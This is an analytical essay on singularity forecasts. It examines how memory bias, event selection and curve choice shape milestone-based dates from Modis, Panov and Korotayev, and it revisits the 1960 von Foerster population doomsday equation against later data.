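These results might not apply to the scientists and historians who compile milestone lists, since the people studied were students and journalists. Pollmann's companion study, *The process of cognitive distance*, compared historians with everyone else. For historians, he used the periods covered by works in Historical Abstracts, an electronic bibliography of historical research. For others, he used the years mentioned in large collections of ordinary text, chiefly the British National Corpus. Attention to the years between 1450 and 1990 declined in a very similar way in both groups, again as an inverse function of distance in time.

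Expertise doesn't seem to protect against the effect, at least when historians choose what to study. But choosing to study a period is different from judging it important. Historians may write more about 1900 than about 1500 because more documents survive from 1900, and a historian who spends a career on the 1930s can still consider printing more important than anything that happened in that decade.

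Recency bias can almost disappear when people deliberately rank events over a long period. A ranking by Time-Life (2020) of the top 100 events of the last millennium puts Gutenberg's Bible first, followed by Columbus's voyage and the Reformation. Only one of its top ten, Hitler's rise to power in 1933, belongs to the twentieth century, which is what an equal share for each century would give. Four of the ten happened before 1500. If important events happened at a steady rate and forgetting followed 4/τ, six or seven of the ten would fall in the last 100 years. Ten entries are few, and the compilers may have deliberately spread their choices across the centuries. Still, a careful ranking of the greatest events need not show the same curve as newspapers.

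None of these studies covers events as old as the oldest entries on milestone lists. Pollmann's newspapers cover ages up to about 800 years. The domestication of fire, some 700,000 years ago, is about ten doublings of age beyond that, and ten billion years is about 24. Over these spans the main problem is loss of records. A compiler learns about the first hearth from archaeology rather than memory, and archaeologists can find only what leaves a trace. Fire leaves charcoal and burnt bone, but an equally important change in how people spoke or shared food might leave nothing. The rate at which such events have vanished from the record is unknown, and there is no particular reason to expect it to follow a law about newspaper mentions.

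### Modis's reply

Modis, who compiled the list behind Korotayev's 2029 date, has made the memory objection as strongly as any of his critics. In a 2012 book chapter, partly reprinted in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025), he asked whether the crowding of recent milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". A woman had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was, or even the internet. He wrote that fading importance alone would explain the pattern of his milestones. The pattern would then have nothing to do with 2045 or any other date.

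In 2025 he still finds some truth in the objection, but he gives three reasons for trusting his results. His list now has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to the arrival of AI in 2023. He argues that if one selects only a handful of the most important events over 700,000 years, their importance will probably last.

Modis's second reason is that his forecasts depend mainly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, and he thinks it is unlikely that anybody has forgotten an event of the utmost importance from the last few centuries. He fits a bell-shaped curve to what he calls the complexity that each milestone adds, which he calculates as one divided by the gap to the next milestone. The milestones before the Renaissance follow a plain exponential trend at very low values, so they hardly affect the fit. The curve peaks at about the present, and he expects the next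 milestone around 2050 to 2052 and longer gaps after that, rather than a singularity.

He adds that a recent milestone is equally unlikely to have gone unnoticed. People recognised the importance of the internet and AI at once, and of nuclear energy even before it arrived.

The first reason is persuasive if the greatest events fade more slowly than the rest. In the model where each event fades at its own rate, events with rates close to zero stay on the list almost indefinitely, so a compiler who could identify those events would lose hardly any of them. The Time-Life ranking suggests that something like this is possible over a thousand years.

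But suppose distance in time shrinks the apparent importance of great and minor events in the same proportion. If importance fades as 1/τ, an event from 500 years ago has to be 25 times as important as one from 20 years ago to look equally important. A stricter threshold shortens the list but leaves that ratio unchanged, so choosing only the greatest events would not correct the bias. The surveys and newspaper counts can't be used to tell which of these possibilities is closer to the truth, because they don't follow great and minor events separately.

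Concentrating on the last six milestones greatly reduces the problem of lost records. Printing, steam engines and nuclear physics all left plenty of evidence, and a compiler with a reference book is unlikely to miss them. It does much less to correct the inflated importance of recent events. Pollmann found that attention declines steeply within the last few centuries, and Modis's fit gets most of its information from that period. This window is short compared with 700,000 years, but long enough for attention to fall 25-fold.

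Modis's milestones lean towards the recent end of that window. A fair comparison with Time-Life excludes AI, which falls outside the last millennium. Of the other five milestones from the Renaissance onward, three date from after 1890, compared with one of the eight Time-Life events from 1455 onward. The difference could come from the subject, since Time-Life includes political events such as the American Declaration of Independence, while Modis is looking for steps in human evolution. It could also come from the habit Modis worried about in 2012. One of the lists he drew on came from ChatGPT, which was trained on human writing and may reproduce the same habit.

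Instant recognition doesn't distinguish lasting importance from temporary prominence. The woman who proposed Facebook also recognised its importance instantly. Modis's reply is about great events that a list might omit, whereas overestimating importance adds events that may not belong.

One doubtful recent entry can make a noticeable difference. Modis earlier expected the milestone after the internet in about 2033, but he now counts AI in 2023 instead. If the internet dates from 1995, the gap after it is 28 years. If AI later turns out not to belong on the list and the next milestone comes in 2033, the gap becomes 38 years and the complexity Modis assigns to the internet falls by about a quarter. The internet's complexity is the last data point in his fit, close to the top of the bell curve.

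Compilers who overrate recent events list too many of them, which shortens the latest gaps between milestones and can hide a slowdown. That bias works against Modis's conclusion that complexity has peaked. Leaving out recent events because they are too hard to judge would favour his conclusion, since it lengthens the latest gaps and makes a steady or accelerating history seem to level off. Modis considers that unlikely, but his evidence is that people recognised the milestones already on his list, which can't show whether he left any out.

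## Milestone lists re-analysed: how the choice of events changes the result

Analysts have calculated most milestone-based singularity dates from two lists, one by Theodore Modis and one by Alexander Panov. These dates range from 2004 to 2058, and Modis himself thinks there will be no singularity. Part of the spread comes from the choice of curve, and the rest comes from decisions about which events to merge, how to date them and where to end the list.

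### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis published his list of milestones in 2002. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he made it and is frank about its weaknesses. He collected 302 events from timelines by scientists and institutions, sorted them by age into a histogram, and looked for peaks. Each peak became one "canonical" milestone, generally dated to the average of its events' dates. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

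The columns of his histogram are wider for older events, so whether two events count as one milestone depends on the ratio of their ages. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, includes the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over some 200 million years. Radio and the transistor belong to different milestones, though they are about half a century apart.

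This kind of merging helps produce shrinking gaps. Suppose a compiler merges all events whose ages differ by less than a factor of 1.5. The ages of neighbouring milestones then differ by at least that factor, so the gap after each milestone is at least a third of its age, whatever happened in history. On Modis's list, the ages of neighbouring milestones differ by a factor of at least 1.55.

Wide columns can't fill a period that has no events, but Modis's sources supplied events for every period. Only one source, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, covers the whole range with dates. Most of the others came from specialists who each covered a limited period, so short periods as well as long ones had someone to identify their turning points. The events were therefore likely to be spread fairly evenly over the powers of ten, and any list with that spread looks hyperbolic.

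The sources are also less independent than they look. Modis refers to thirteen independent timelines, but later in the same chapter he says only twelve of the fifteen he used were independent. One arrived without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He says the other twelve heavily biased both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class.

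This matters because Ray Kurzweil overlaid fifteen lists on a chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* to show that the trend didn't depend on one person's selection. Most of the lists cover only part of the range, so only a few people's judgments support any one stretch of the trend. If they all covered the same period, even twelve lists would be a reasonable number.

### Turning dates into change

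A list of dates doesn't say how much changed at each one. Modis gets a number by defining the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, which gives

change = constant / gap.

He calculates what he calls change, or complexity in later papers, as the inverse of the gap and doesn't measure it separately. The calculation gives the first orangutan the same importance as writing, so if recent milestones are really less important than old ones, it overstates recent change.

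The fit doesn't depend on the names of the events. Modis's 2012 table puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, treats this order as a misprint and swaps the two dates. The swap doesn't change any curve, because both dates are still on the list.

### One list, two futures

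Modis plotted change against the number of the milestone (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of the calendar year, and fitted two curves. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. The two fitted curves are almost identical for most of the list but give very different dates for the next five milestones.

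| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential column, each gap is a little less than half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite date in the early 2020s. This "exponential" is therefore a singularity model. If every gap is q times the previous one, the time left before they run out is the current gap divided by (1 − q), and the rate of milestones is

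1 / ((1 − q)·(t* − t)).

With q at about 0.47, as in Modis's fit, this is 1.9/(t* − t). A curve that is exponential in the number of milestones is hyperbolic in calendar time.

Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the acceleration exponential, since an exponential function has no singularity. Their dispute is partly over terms. Korotayev is right if the horizontal axis shows years, but "exponential" correctly describes the same pattern if the axis shows milestone numbers.

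Much of the difference between the two forecasts comes from one gap between milestones. The exponential predicts a milestone about 29 years after the one in 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy), but the next one on the list (the internet and the human genome) comes 45 years later, in 1995. Only the bell curve can bend to fit this long gap. Modis thinks the last point and the slightly better fit both favour the logistic, but he calls these arguments weak. They are weak, especially since the dates at both ends of the gap are averages of events that happened years apart.

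Later events provided a better test. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, points out that the exponential predicted five new milestones by 2021 and that he had seen none. This is good evidence against an exponential that reaches infinity in the early 2020s, if one accepts his judgment of what counts as a milestone.

It is weaker evidence against a hyperbola with a later singularity date. Korotayev's curve for the same list reaches infinity in 2029. Extended from 1995, it predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A compiler who expected them could choose CRISPR gene editing for 2012, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and AI chatbots for 2024, while a sceptic could reject all three. A milestone forecast is therefore hard to falsify unless someone sets the criteria in advance.

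### Drum's extension of Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil used Modis's data for some of his charts but did not calculate a singularity date from them. Korotayev finds no attempt in Kurzweil's book to extend the line in these charts mathematically, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 differs from the one the milestones give. In 2005 Kevin Drum extended the line and found that it put the singularity at that time. Kurzweil replied that extending a log-log plot in this way is not valid.

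Kurzweil has a point about the future, since an axis of years before the present cannot show it. But Drum also extended the line over the 30 years before 2005, and that part can be checked against events. If each gap is half of the age at which it begins, a milestone 30 years ago should have been followed by others about 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Modis's list has only the internet and the genome in that period.

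A hyperbola that ends in 2029 passes Drum's test, but the straight line on Kurzweil's chart still fails it. The hyperbola had 54 years left in 1975 and 24 in 2005, so the remaining time halved just over once, and there should have been about one milestone in that period. However, the analyst has to choose the end date, t*, to fit the data, and choosing a later t* is a way of allowing for too few recent milestones.

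### Two lists, almost the same hyperbola

Korotayev had serious doubts when he first saw these lists. He still has many complaints about which events Modis and Panov chose and how they dated them. He began to take the lists seriously when he fitted the same type of equation to both and got nearly the same answer:

Modis: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

He argues that neither man could have influenced the other. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew about the other's list. Modis used English-language sources, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another nine were Russian translations. The two bibliographies have nothing in common. (An English version of Panov's paper added some articles from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev worked from the Russian version.)

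Modis's and Panov's milestone lists differ a lot. Modis's has 27 entries, not counting the Big Bang, and Panov's has 20. Only one entry, the origin of life four billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

Korotayev argues persuasively that nobody copied anybody. But he takes the similarity of the equations as a sign of a law of evolution, and both numbers in them have more ordinary explanations.

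The numerator depends mainly on how many entries the compiler allowed. If 27 entries are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from ten billion years to 34 years before 2029, it is about 1.9. With 14 entries it would be about 1.3, and with 50 about 3. It can't fall below 1, because no gap between entries can be longer than the time left before t*. So any two people who cover the history of the planet in a few dozen entries will get similar numerators.

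The singularity date depends on a few recent gaps between events. If t* were 30 years later, the time remaining would hardly change proportionally for an event a million years ago, but it would change a lot for an event in 1950. One can see this by keeping the value 2.054 and calculating t* separately from each gap on Modis's list.

| Milestone | Year | Gap to the next | t* from this gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
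| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

The 2029 date is close to a compromise between the last three rows. The fit's very high R² comes from the billions of years before them, which contain almost no information about t*.

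Korotayev's equations also have the form that forgetting predicts for events occurring at a steady rate. The simplest version of forgetting puts t* at the date when the compiler finished the list. It fails here because Modis counted back from 2000 and Panov presented his list in 2003, but the fitted dates are 29 and 24 years later, respectively. A version in which compilers also hesitate to include very recent events predicts a delay of about this kind. It also predicts that two lists compiled within a few years of each other, as these were, will give similar dates even if their compilers worked independently and used different sources.

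In 1909, the historian Henry Adams assumed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, would be followed by an electrical phase of 17 years and another phase of four, which brought him to 1921. That is only 12 years after he wrote, as the forgetting hypothesis would suggest. But Korotayev notes that a second version of Adams's calculation gave 2025, very near Korotayev's own dates. Adams's phases are also not a milestone list, so his example is weak evidence either way.

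### Counting back from 2000 or from 2020

Korotayev gets a singularity date of 2029, while Bellina and colleagues get 2058. Most of the difference seems to arise because Bellina and colleagues counted the ages on Modis's list back from 2020, whereas Modis counted from 2000. Their table has the same ages as his, such as 4,907 years for the wheel and writing and five for the internet and the genome, so it puts the internet milestone in 2015 instead of 1995.

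They did adjust Panov's ages correctly. His information revolution of 1950 appears as 70 years before 2020 and the collapse of the Communist bloc as 30 years before, so the error affects only one of their two fits.

Counting from 2000 makes every date on the Modis list 20 years earlier and moves t* from 2058 to 2038. This accounts for 20 of the 29 years between their date and Korotayev's, and their margin of 18 years either way covers the remaining nine. Their forecast for the next milestone moves from 2045 to 2025, and the one after that from 2065 to 2045.

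The last gap has a strong influence in their method. They force the fitted line to pass through it, so that

t* = year in which the last gap begins + last gap / β,

where β is the rate at which gaps shrink as t* approaches. For Modis's list, β is 0.513, so every extra year in the last gap moves t* by about two years. For Panov's, β is 0.608 and the last gap runs for 40 years from 1950, which gives 2016. If Panov had ended with the internet in 1995 instead of the end of Soviet communism, t* would be about 2024. Bellina and colleagues recognise this dependence on the endpoint and call the exact date ambiguous and arbitrary.

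| List | Analyst and method | t* |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis, exponential in milestone number | early 2020s |
| Modis | Modis, logistic | none |
| Modis | Korotayev, hyperbola | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues, ages counted from 2020 | 2058 |
| Modis | The same fit, ages counted from 2000 | 2038 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev, hyperbola | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |

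Panov published his own date of 2004 almost as soon as that year arrived, and Korotayev mentions that Panov went on to study the slowdown of science and technology. The two lists agree only under Korotayev's method. Under the corrected version of Bellina and colleagues' method, their dates are 22 years apart.

### How few events it takes

Three events are enough to calculate a singularity date. If the gap between the first two is g₁ and the gap between the last two is g₂, and later gaps keep shrinking by the same ratio, then

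t* = date of the last event + g₂² / (g₁ − g₂).

The formula puts the singularity in 1540 for the three events of Schmidhuber's imaginary historian (printing, Columbus and the Reformation), which are 48 and 24 years apart. Suppose the historian had instead used the Gutenberg Bible (1455), Columbus and Luther's theses (1517). The turning points are the same and their dates differ only slightly, but the gaps become 37 and 25 years and the singularity moves to 1569.

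Modern lists are no more stable over short stretches. In Modis's list, the milestones of 1775, 1900 and 1950 give a singularity in 1983, but those of 1900, 1950 and 1995 give one in 2400 because the gaps between them are almost equal.

Schmidhuber also gives a short list of his own for computing. It starts with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator in 1623, followed about two centuries later by Charles Babbage's plans for a program-controlled computer. The theory of Gödel and Turing and the first working machines came another century later, and the World Wide Web came half a century after that, in 1990. If the gaps keep halving, the next breakthrough is due by 2015, and the series converges between 2030 and 2040.

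This list depends on what Schmidhuber leaves out. He describes the change from relays to tubes to transistors as fairly predictable progress "without earth-shaking events". Modis puts the transistor among the 28 most important events since the Big Bang. If Schmidhuber had included it at 1947, the last two gaps would be roughly 11 and 43 years, and the series would no longer converge. Either choice is defensible, since the transistor can be seen as a faster switch or as the start of modern electronics.

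In his 1983 book *Mindsteps to the Cosmos*, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins identified only five "mindsteps", or changes in how people understood their place in the universe, and found an equation for their dates. The equation put the next three in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the end of the series in 2053. Each gap is a quarter of the previous one, so a gap of 24 years is followed by one of six.

A curve like this has three adjustable numbers: the final date, the ratio between successive gaps, and the overall scale. With five points, only two are left to test it. Hawkins also chose which five changes to count, so those two are not a fully independent check.

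### Lists that show no acceleration today

Other ways of choosing events lead to different conclusions about the present. In 2007 the anthropologist Robert Aunger tried to remove personal judgment from the selection by counting an event as a major transition only if it led to a new, stable level of energy flow through a system. From the resulting list, he concluded that the pace of change is not accelerating at present. His criterion is clearer than "importance", but it may leave out low-energy changes that matter a lot to people.

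Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, used a much longer list. In 2005 he took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He found that innovations per head peaked in 1873 and had been falling since, and his fitted curve projected a drop to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. He also found that US patents per head peaked in 1915. Korotayev cites his work as part of the evidence that technological growth has begun to slow.

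Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so if the number of innovations per year had stayed the same, the number per person would have fallen by more than three quarters. Huebner's figures therefore show a fall in innovations per person, which is compatible with a steady or even rising total. That fall is still a problem for the usual explanation of hyperbolic growth, in which twice as many people have twice as many ideas.

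Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and no measure of innovation. Critics say something similar about the lists in Kurzweil's own book. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation takes place inside complicated products, where historians don't notice it. A new car, for example, contains many inventions that will never be listed separately. If he is right, any list of separate events will undercount recent progress.

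Memory effects could distort Huebner's count in either direction. Better records of recent times should inflate the later figures, which would make a decline more striking. But editors of reference books may also wait to see which recent inventions last, and this would lower the counts for the most recent years in any such book. That might explain a dip over the last few decades before publication, but it is a poor explanation for a fall that began in the 1870s.

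### AI joins the list

For his 2025 list of 14 milestones, Modis started from 128 events and again sorted them into columns that get wider with age.

The new list has fewer sources than the old one. Modis kept Sagan's calendar, a set of 25 events from the biochemist Paul Boyer, and another 25 he had compiled with a colleague. He added 25 from ChatGPT, about a fifth of the total, which he checked and edited. Four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, each suggested one or two additions after seeing the list. Seeing it first probably made them less likely to propose a very different one. In a second analysis, Modis used only the 56 events mentioned at least twice, but repetition is weak support when the contributors have read each other's work or the same books.

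The dates also changed considerably. The old list has Homo sapiens appearing 555,000 years ago and taming fire 325,000 years ago. The new one puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and the appearance of Homo sapiens about 267,000 years ago. These changes hardly affect Modis's forecast, because milestones this old have almost no weight in the fit, but they give some idea of how uncertain a single date is.

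Modis had forecast a milestone for about 2033, and in his 2022 paper he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars. In his 2025 paper, he replaces it with AI, dated 2023, and says that AI came ten years early. He could also have concluded that the logistic curve was wrong by ten years out of 38. The exponential forecast was 14 years too early, and the corrected forecast of Bellina and colleagues (2025) would have been the closest of the three.

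All of these comparisons count AI as a single milestone and date it to 2023. Modis dates milestones by when society began to feel their impact significantly. Someone dating AI by the technical breakthroughs in deep learning might choose 2012, three years after the exponential forecast and 21 years before the logistic one. Because the forecasts did not specify what the milestone would be, the same technology can support either curve.

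With AI included, the last four gaps on the list are still getting shorter, at 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Modis nevertheless concludes from the fitted bell curve that complexity is at its maximum and will soon decline, with the next milestone due between 2050 and 2052 and another between 2085 and 2092. The curve peaks at milestone number 13.75, but the last data point is number 13, because nobody can calculate the complexity of AI until the next milestone arrives. The whole decline is therefore an extrapolation, with no data beyond the peak.

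The peak has also moved. The earlier fit put it in the mid-1990s, at what was then the latest milestone, and the new one puts it between the internet and AI. Kelly complained that the singularity always seems to be near, and Modis's maximum has likewise stayed near the present so far.

A different curve gives the opposite forecast. A straight line through those last four gaps, plotted against the years in which they begin, reaches zero in about 2047. This implies a singularity within two years of Kurzweil's date, although Modis uses the same list to argue that there won't be one. Four points are far too few to take 2047 seriously, but Modis's decline depends on the same few gaps.

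## Population and output series refitted with other data, dates and equations

Analysts who use estimates of world population and output don't have to pick events, but they still have to choose which estimates to use, which years to cover, and which equation to fit. The forecast made in 1960 of an infinite population is a good test of how much these choices matter, because the predicted date has now passed.

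### The 1960 forecast

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published the forecast in *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth slows as its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle because people can communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale and protect itself better, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

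They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a constant to estimate from the data. With k = 1, this is ordinary hyperbolic growth. They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, taken from encyclopaedias, almanacs, a United Nations bulletin and similar sources, and left out any that they suspected of merely repeating another. The best fit was

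N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The margin of error was 0.009 for the exponent and 5.5 years for the date.

A date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) claims that 13 November was simply von Foerster's birthday and did not come from a model. It was his birthday, but it also agrees with the fit. The second decimal place covers about four days, so von Foerster could choose among them. The margin of 5.5 years either way is too wide to identify a day, so naming one was a joke.

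TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster wanted to warn of the trouble ahead for any population whose growth keeps accelerating. He did not expect an infinite number of people. He and his colleagues thought that technology would continue to provide enough food, as it had for a hundred generations, and that the danger was crowding. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of controlling births to reduce the average family to a little over two children.

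People still repeat the remark that Charlemagne could have forecast the singularity to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. It comes from the 1960 paper, which also gives an error of 110 years for Elizabeth I and about ten for its own authors. The paper calls the calculation simple but does not show it. The calculation also assumes that Charlemagne would have used the equation chosen in 1960, so it can't show whether anybody in the year 800 would have picked that equation.

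The improvement from Charlemagne's estimate to the 1960 one is also smaller than it looks, because most of it comes from making the estimate closer to the date. In 800 there were about 1,227 years to go, so an error of 300 years is a quarter of the remaining time. Napoleon's error in 1804 and the error in 1960 are each about a seventh of the time then remaining.

The authors were confident partly because they extended the curve only 4% beyond the period their data covered. Johansen and Sornette later used the same percentage to defend their own date. But the curve climbs from under 3 billion people to infinity in that last 4%, so even a small extension in time implies an enormous increase in population.

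### Projection or forecast?

The first published objections are in Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961), a group of letters that *Science* printed with a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. The argument continued into 1962. Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists a piece from that year in which the same three authors contrast "projections" with "forecasts".

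Demographers usually publish projections, which calculate what will happen if birth and death rates follow a stated path. A forecast is an unconditional claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper contains both, since its subtitle says the population will approach infinity only if it grows as it did over the last two millennia, but in the text the authors claim to predict doomsday to within ten years. The equation can be wrong about 2026 if it is treated as evidence of a law of human population growth, but not if it is treated as a projection.

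According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics objected that the model did not fully account for practical limits on how fast a population can grow. The model's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so it reaches 2% in 1977 and 4% in 2002. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of humanity, so if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The model passes that rate in late 2022, about four years before the singularity. The equation therefore had to fail by then, and almost certainly decades earlier.

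### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

For about 30 years, population data gave the critics little support. The population in 1960 was about 3.0 billion, compared with 2.8 billion on the curve, and it stayed ahead of the curve. The curve reaches 4 billion in 1980, but *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, a working paper from 1979, describes the world as already passing 4 billion. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" there in 1987.

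| World population | Year on the 1960 curve | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1998 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2010 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |

The actual year for 5 billion comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), and the other three from Yeni Şafak's *Dünya nüfusu kaç kişi?*, which relies on United Nations data.

The historian Alan MacEachern, whose comments appear in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), said that the equation did better for a time than most demographers' forecasts, including in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to lag behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of the equation in 1994. The two accounts hardly disagree, because slightly different population estimates could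 easily move the crossing by a year. If the population rose in a straight line from 5 to 6 billion, it crossed the curve in about the middle of 1993.

Comparing growth rates instead of population totals could have shown years before 1993 that the equation had failed. In 1987, when Umpleby found the population above the curve, the curve's growth rate was 2.5% a year and rising, but the actual rate averaged 1.7% over the next 11 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News also cites, dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, a few years after the forecast. The population stayed above the curve for so long because it had started about 8% above it and its growth rate did not fall below the curve's until the 1970s.

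For July 2026, the curve gives a population of about 480 billion. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports that the US Census Bureau projected 8.2 billion for that month. On 13 November, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference", which Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes.

The forecast failed much as von Foerster had hoped, with women having fewer children. In dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the demographer Frank Swiaczny puts the average number of children per woman at four in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now, close to the family size the peoplo-stat was meant to achieve. Births also fell in many countries that had no policy of limiting them, which weakens the case that the forecast worked as a warning.

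Some supporters of the model think the slowdown is compatible with it. Sandberg describes Francis Heylighen's suggestion that people now have fewer children and invest more in each. Those children would then contribute more to technology, so the underlying acceleration could continue even though it no longer appears in population figures. That may be true, but the prediction would then be about something much harder to measure than population, which governments count.

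### How t* moves with the dates

Under hyperbolic growth, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. Two points determine a straight line, so two population figures are enough for a singularity date. If the population was N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, then

t* = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) · N₁ / (N₂ − N₁).

The population took 37 years to double, from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987. N₁/(N₂ − N₁) is therefore 1, and the formula puts t* another 37 years later, in 2024. The table gives t* for other periods, calculated the same way. Its figures up to 1950 come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997).

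| Period | Population (billions) | Growth per year | t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1850 | 0.5 to 1.13 | 0.4% | 2009 |
| 1850–1950 | 1.13 to 2.5 | 0.8% | 2032 |
| 1950–1987 | 2.5 to 5 | 1.9% | 2024 |
| 1987–1998 | 5 to 6 | 1.7% | 2053 |
| 1998–2010 | 6 to 7 | 1.3% | 2082 |
| 2010–2022 | 7 to 8 | 1.1% | 2106 |

In the first three rows, which span more than 300 years, the singularity date t* stays within a range of about 25 years, even though the growth rate rises more than fourfold. An analyst in 1987 had good reason to take the hyperbola seriously. After 1987, t* moves later by more than one year per calendar year.

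Longer periods hide some of this movement in the singularity date. World population was 1.65 billion in 1900, 3.02 billion in 1960, 6.15 billion in 2000 and 7.84 billion in 2020. The figures for 1900 and 1960 give a singularity in 2032, those for 1960 and 2020 give 2058, and those for 2000 and 2020 give 2093. An analyst can therefore get an earlier singularity by starting the series earlier.

When an analyst keeps refitting a hyperbola to the latest 12 years of data, the speed at which t* recedes depends on the type of growth. If growth is hyperbolic, t* stays fixed. If growth is exponential, t* moves one year later each year, so the singularity stays the same distance away. If growth is linear, t* moves two years later each year. Between the last two rows of the table, t* moved 24 years later in the space of 12, because the world has been adding a billion people about every 12 years.

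### Why a high R² says little

Singularity models often have an R² of 0.99 or more. R² is the share of the variation in a series, measured as squared distance from the average, that the curve accounts for. In a series that has more than tripled, nearly all of that variation comes from the rise itself, so any curve that rises by about the right amount will have a high R².

The population figures for 1950, 1987, 1998, 2010 and 2022 are enough to show this. Here are the results of fitting three equations to them.

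| Equation | R² | Population in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.996 | 9.7 billion |
| Exponential | 0.989 | 12.6 billion |
| Hyperbola | 0.94 | infinite |

The three values of R² are not strictly comparable, since the exponential was fitted as a straight line to the logarithm of N and the hyperbola as a straight line to 1/N. Many people would consider an R² of 0.94 a good fit, but this hyperbola puts the 2022 population at 10.6 billion, a third too high. An error at the most recent date is especially bad for a forecast.

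Successive deviations from the fitted curve also aren't independent in a population series. Next year's population is this year's plus births and minus deaths, so a plague or a baby boom can push the series off the curve for decades. Twenty-four estimates of one growing population therefore contain much less information than 24 separate experiments. The margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 forecast was calculated as if the estimates were independent and the equation were correct.

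Judging a fit by eye is even less strict. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an app for adjusting the 1960 equation, suggests that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives "a reasonably nice fit". If that curve passes through 8 billion in 2022, it gives 3.7 billion people in 1950, about 50% more than the actual number. An error of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers two thousand years.

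Curves that level off have the same problem. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to more than a century of US censuses. It matched them closely and had a ceiling of about 197 million people. The United States passed that number in the 1960s and had about 342.6 million people in July 2026, according to Tulsa Today. Pearl and Reed had excellent data by the standards of this field, but data collected while growth is still speeding up contain very little information about where it will stop.

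### Ancient populations are largely guesses

Even the current population is somewhat uncertain. The Census Bureau estimates that the world reached 8 billion people in 2023 and puts the mid-2026 population at 8.2 billion, while the United Nations estimates that it reached 8 billion in 2022 and is about 8.3 billion now. A difference of 1% hardly affects a fit, but estimates for the distant past differ by a factor of two or more.

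The 1960 equation gives about 95 million people in AD 1. Since the curve typically missed its data by only 7%, the estimates that von Foerster and his colleagues used for that period can't have been very different. Most later estimates for AD 1 lie between 170 and 400 million, so the curve closely fitted numbers that later researchers have raised roughly two to four times.

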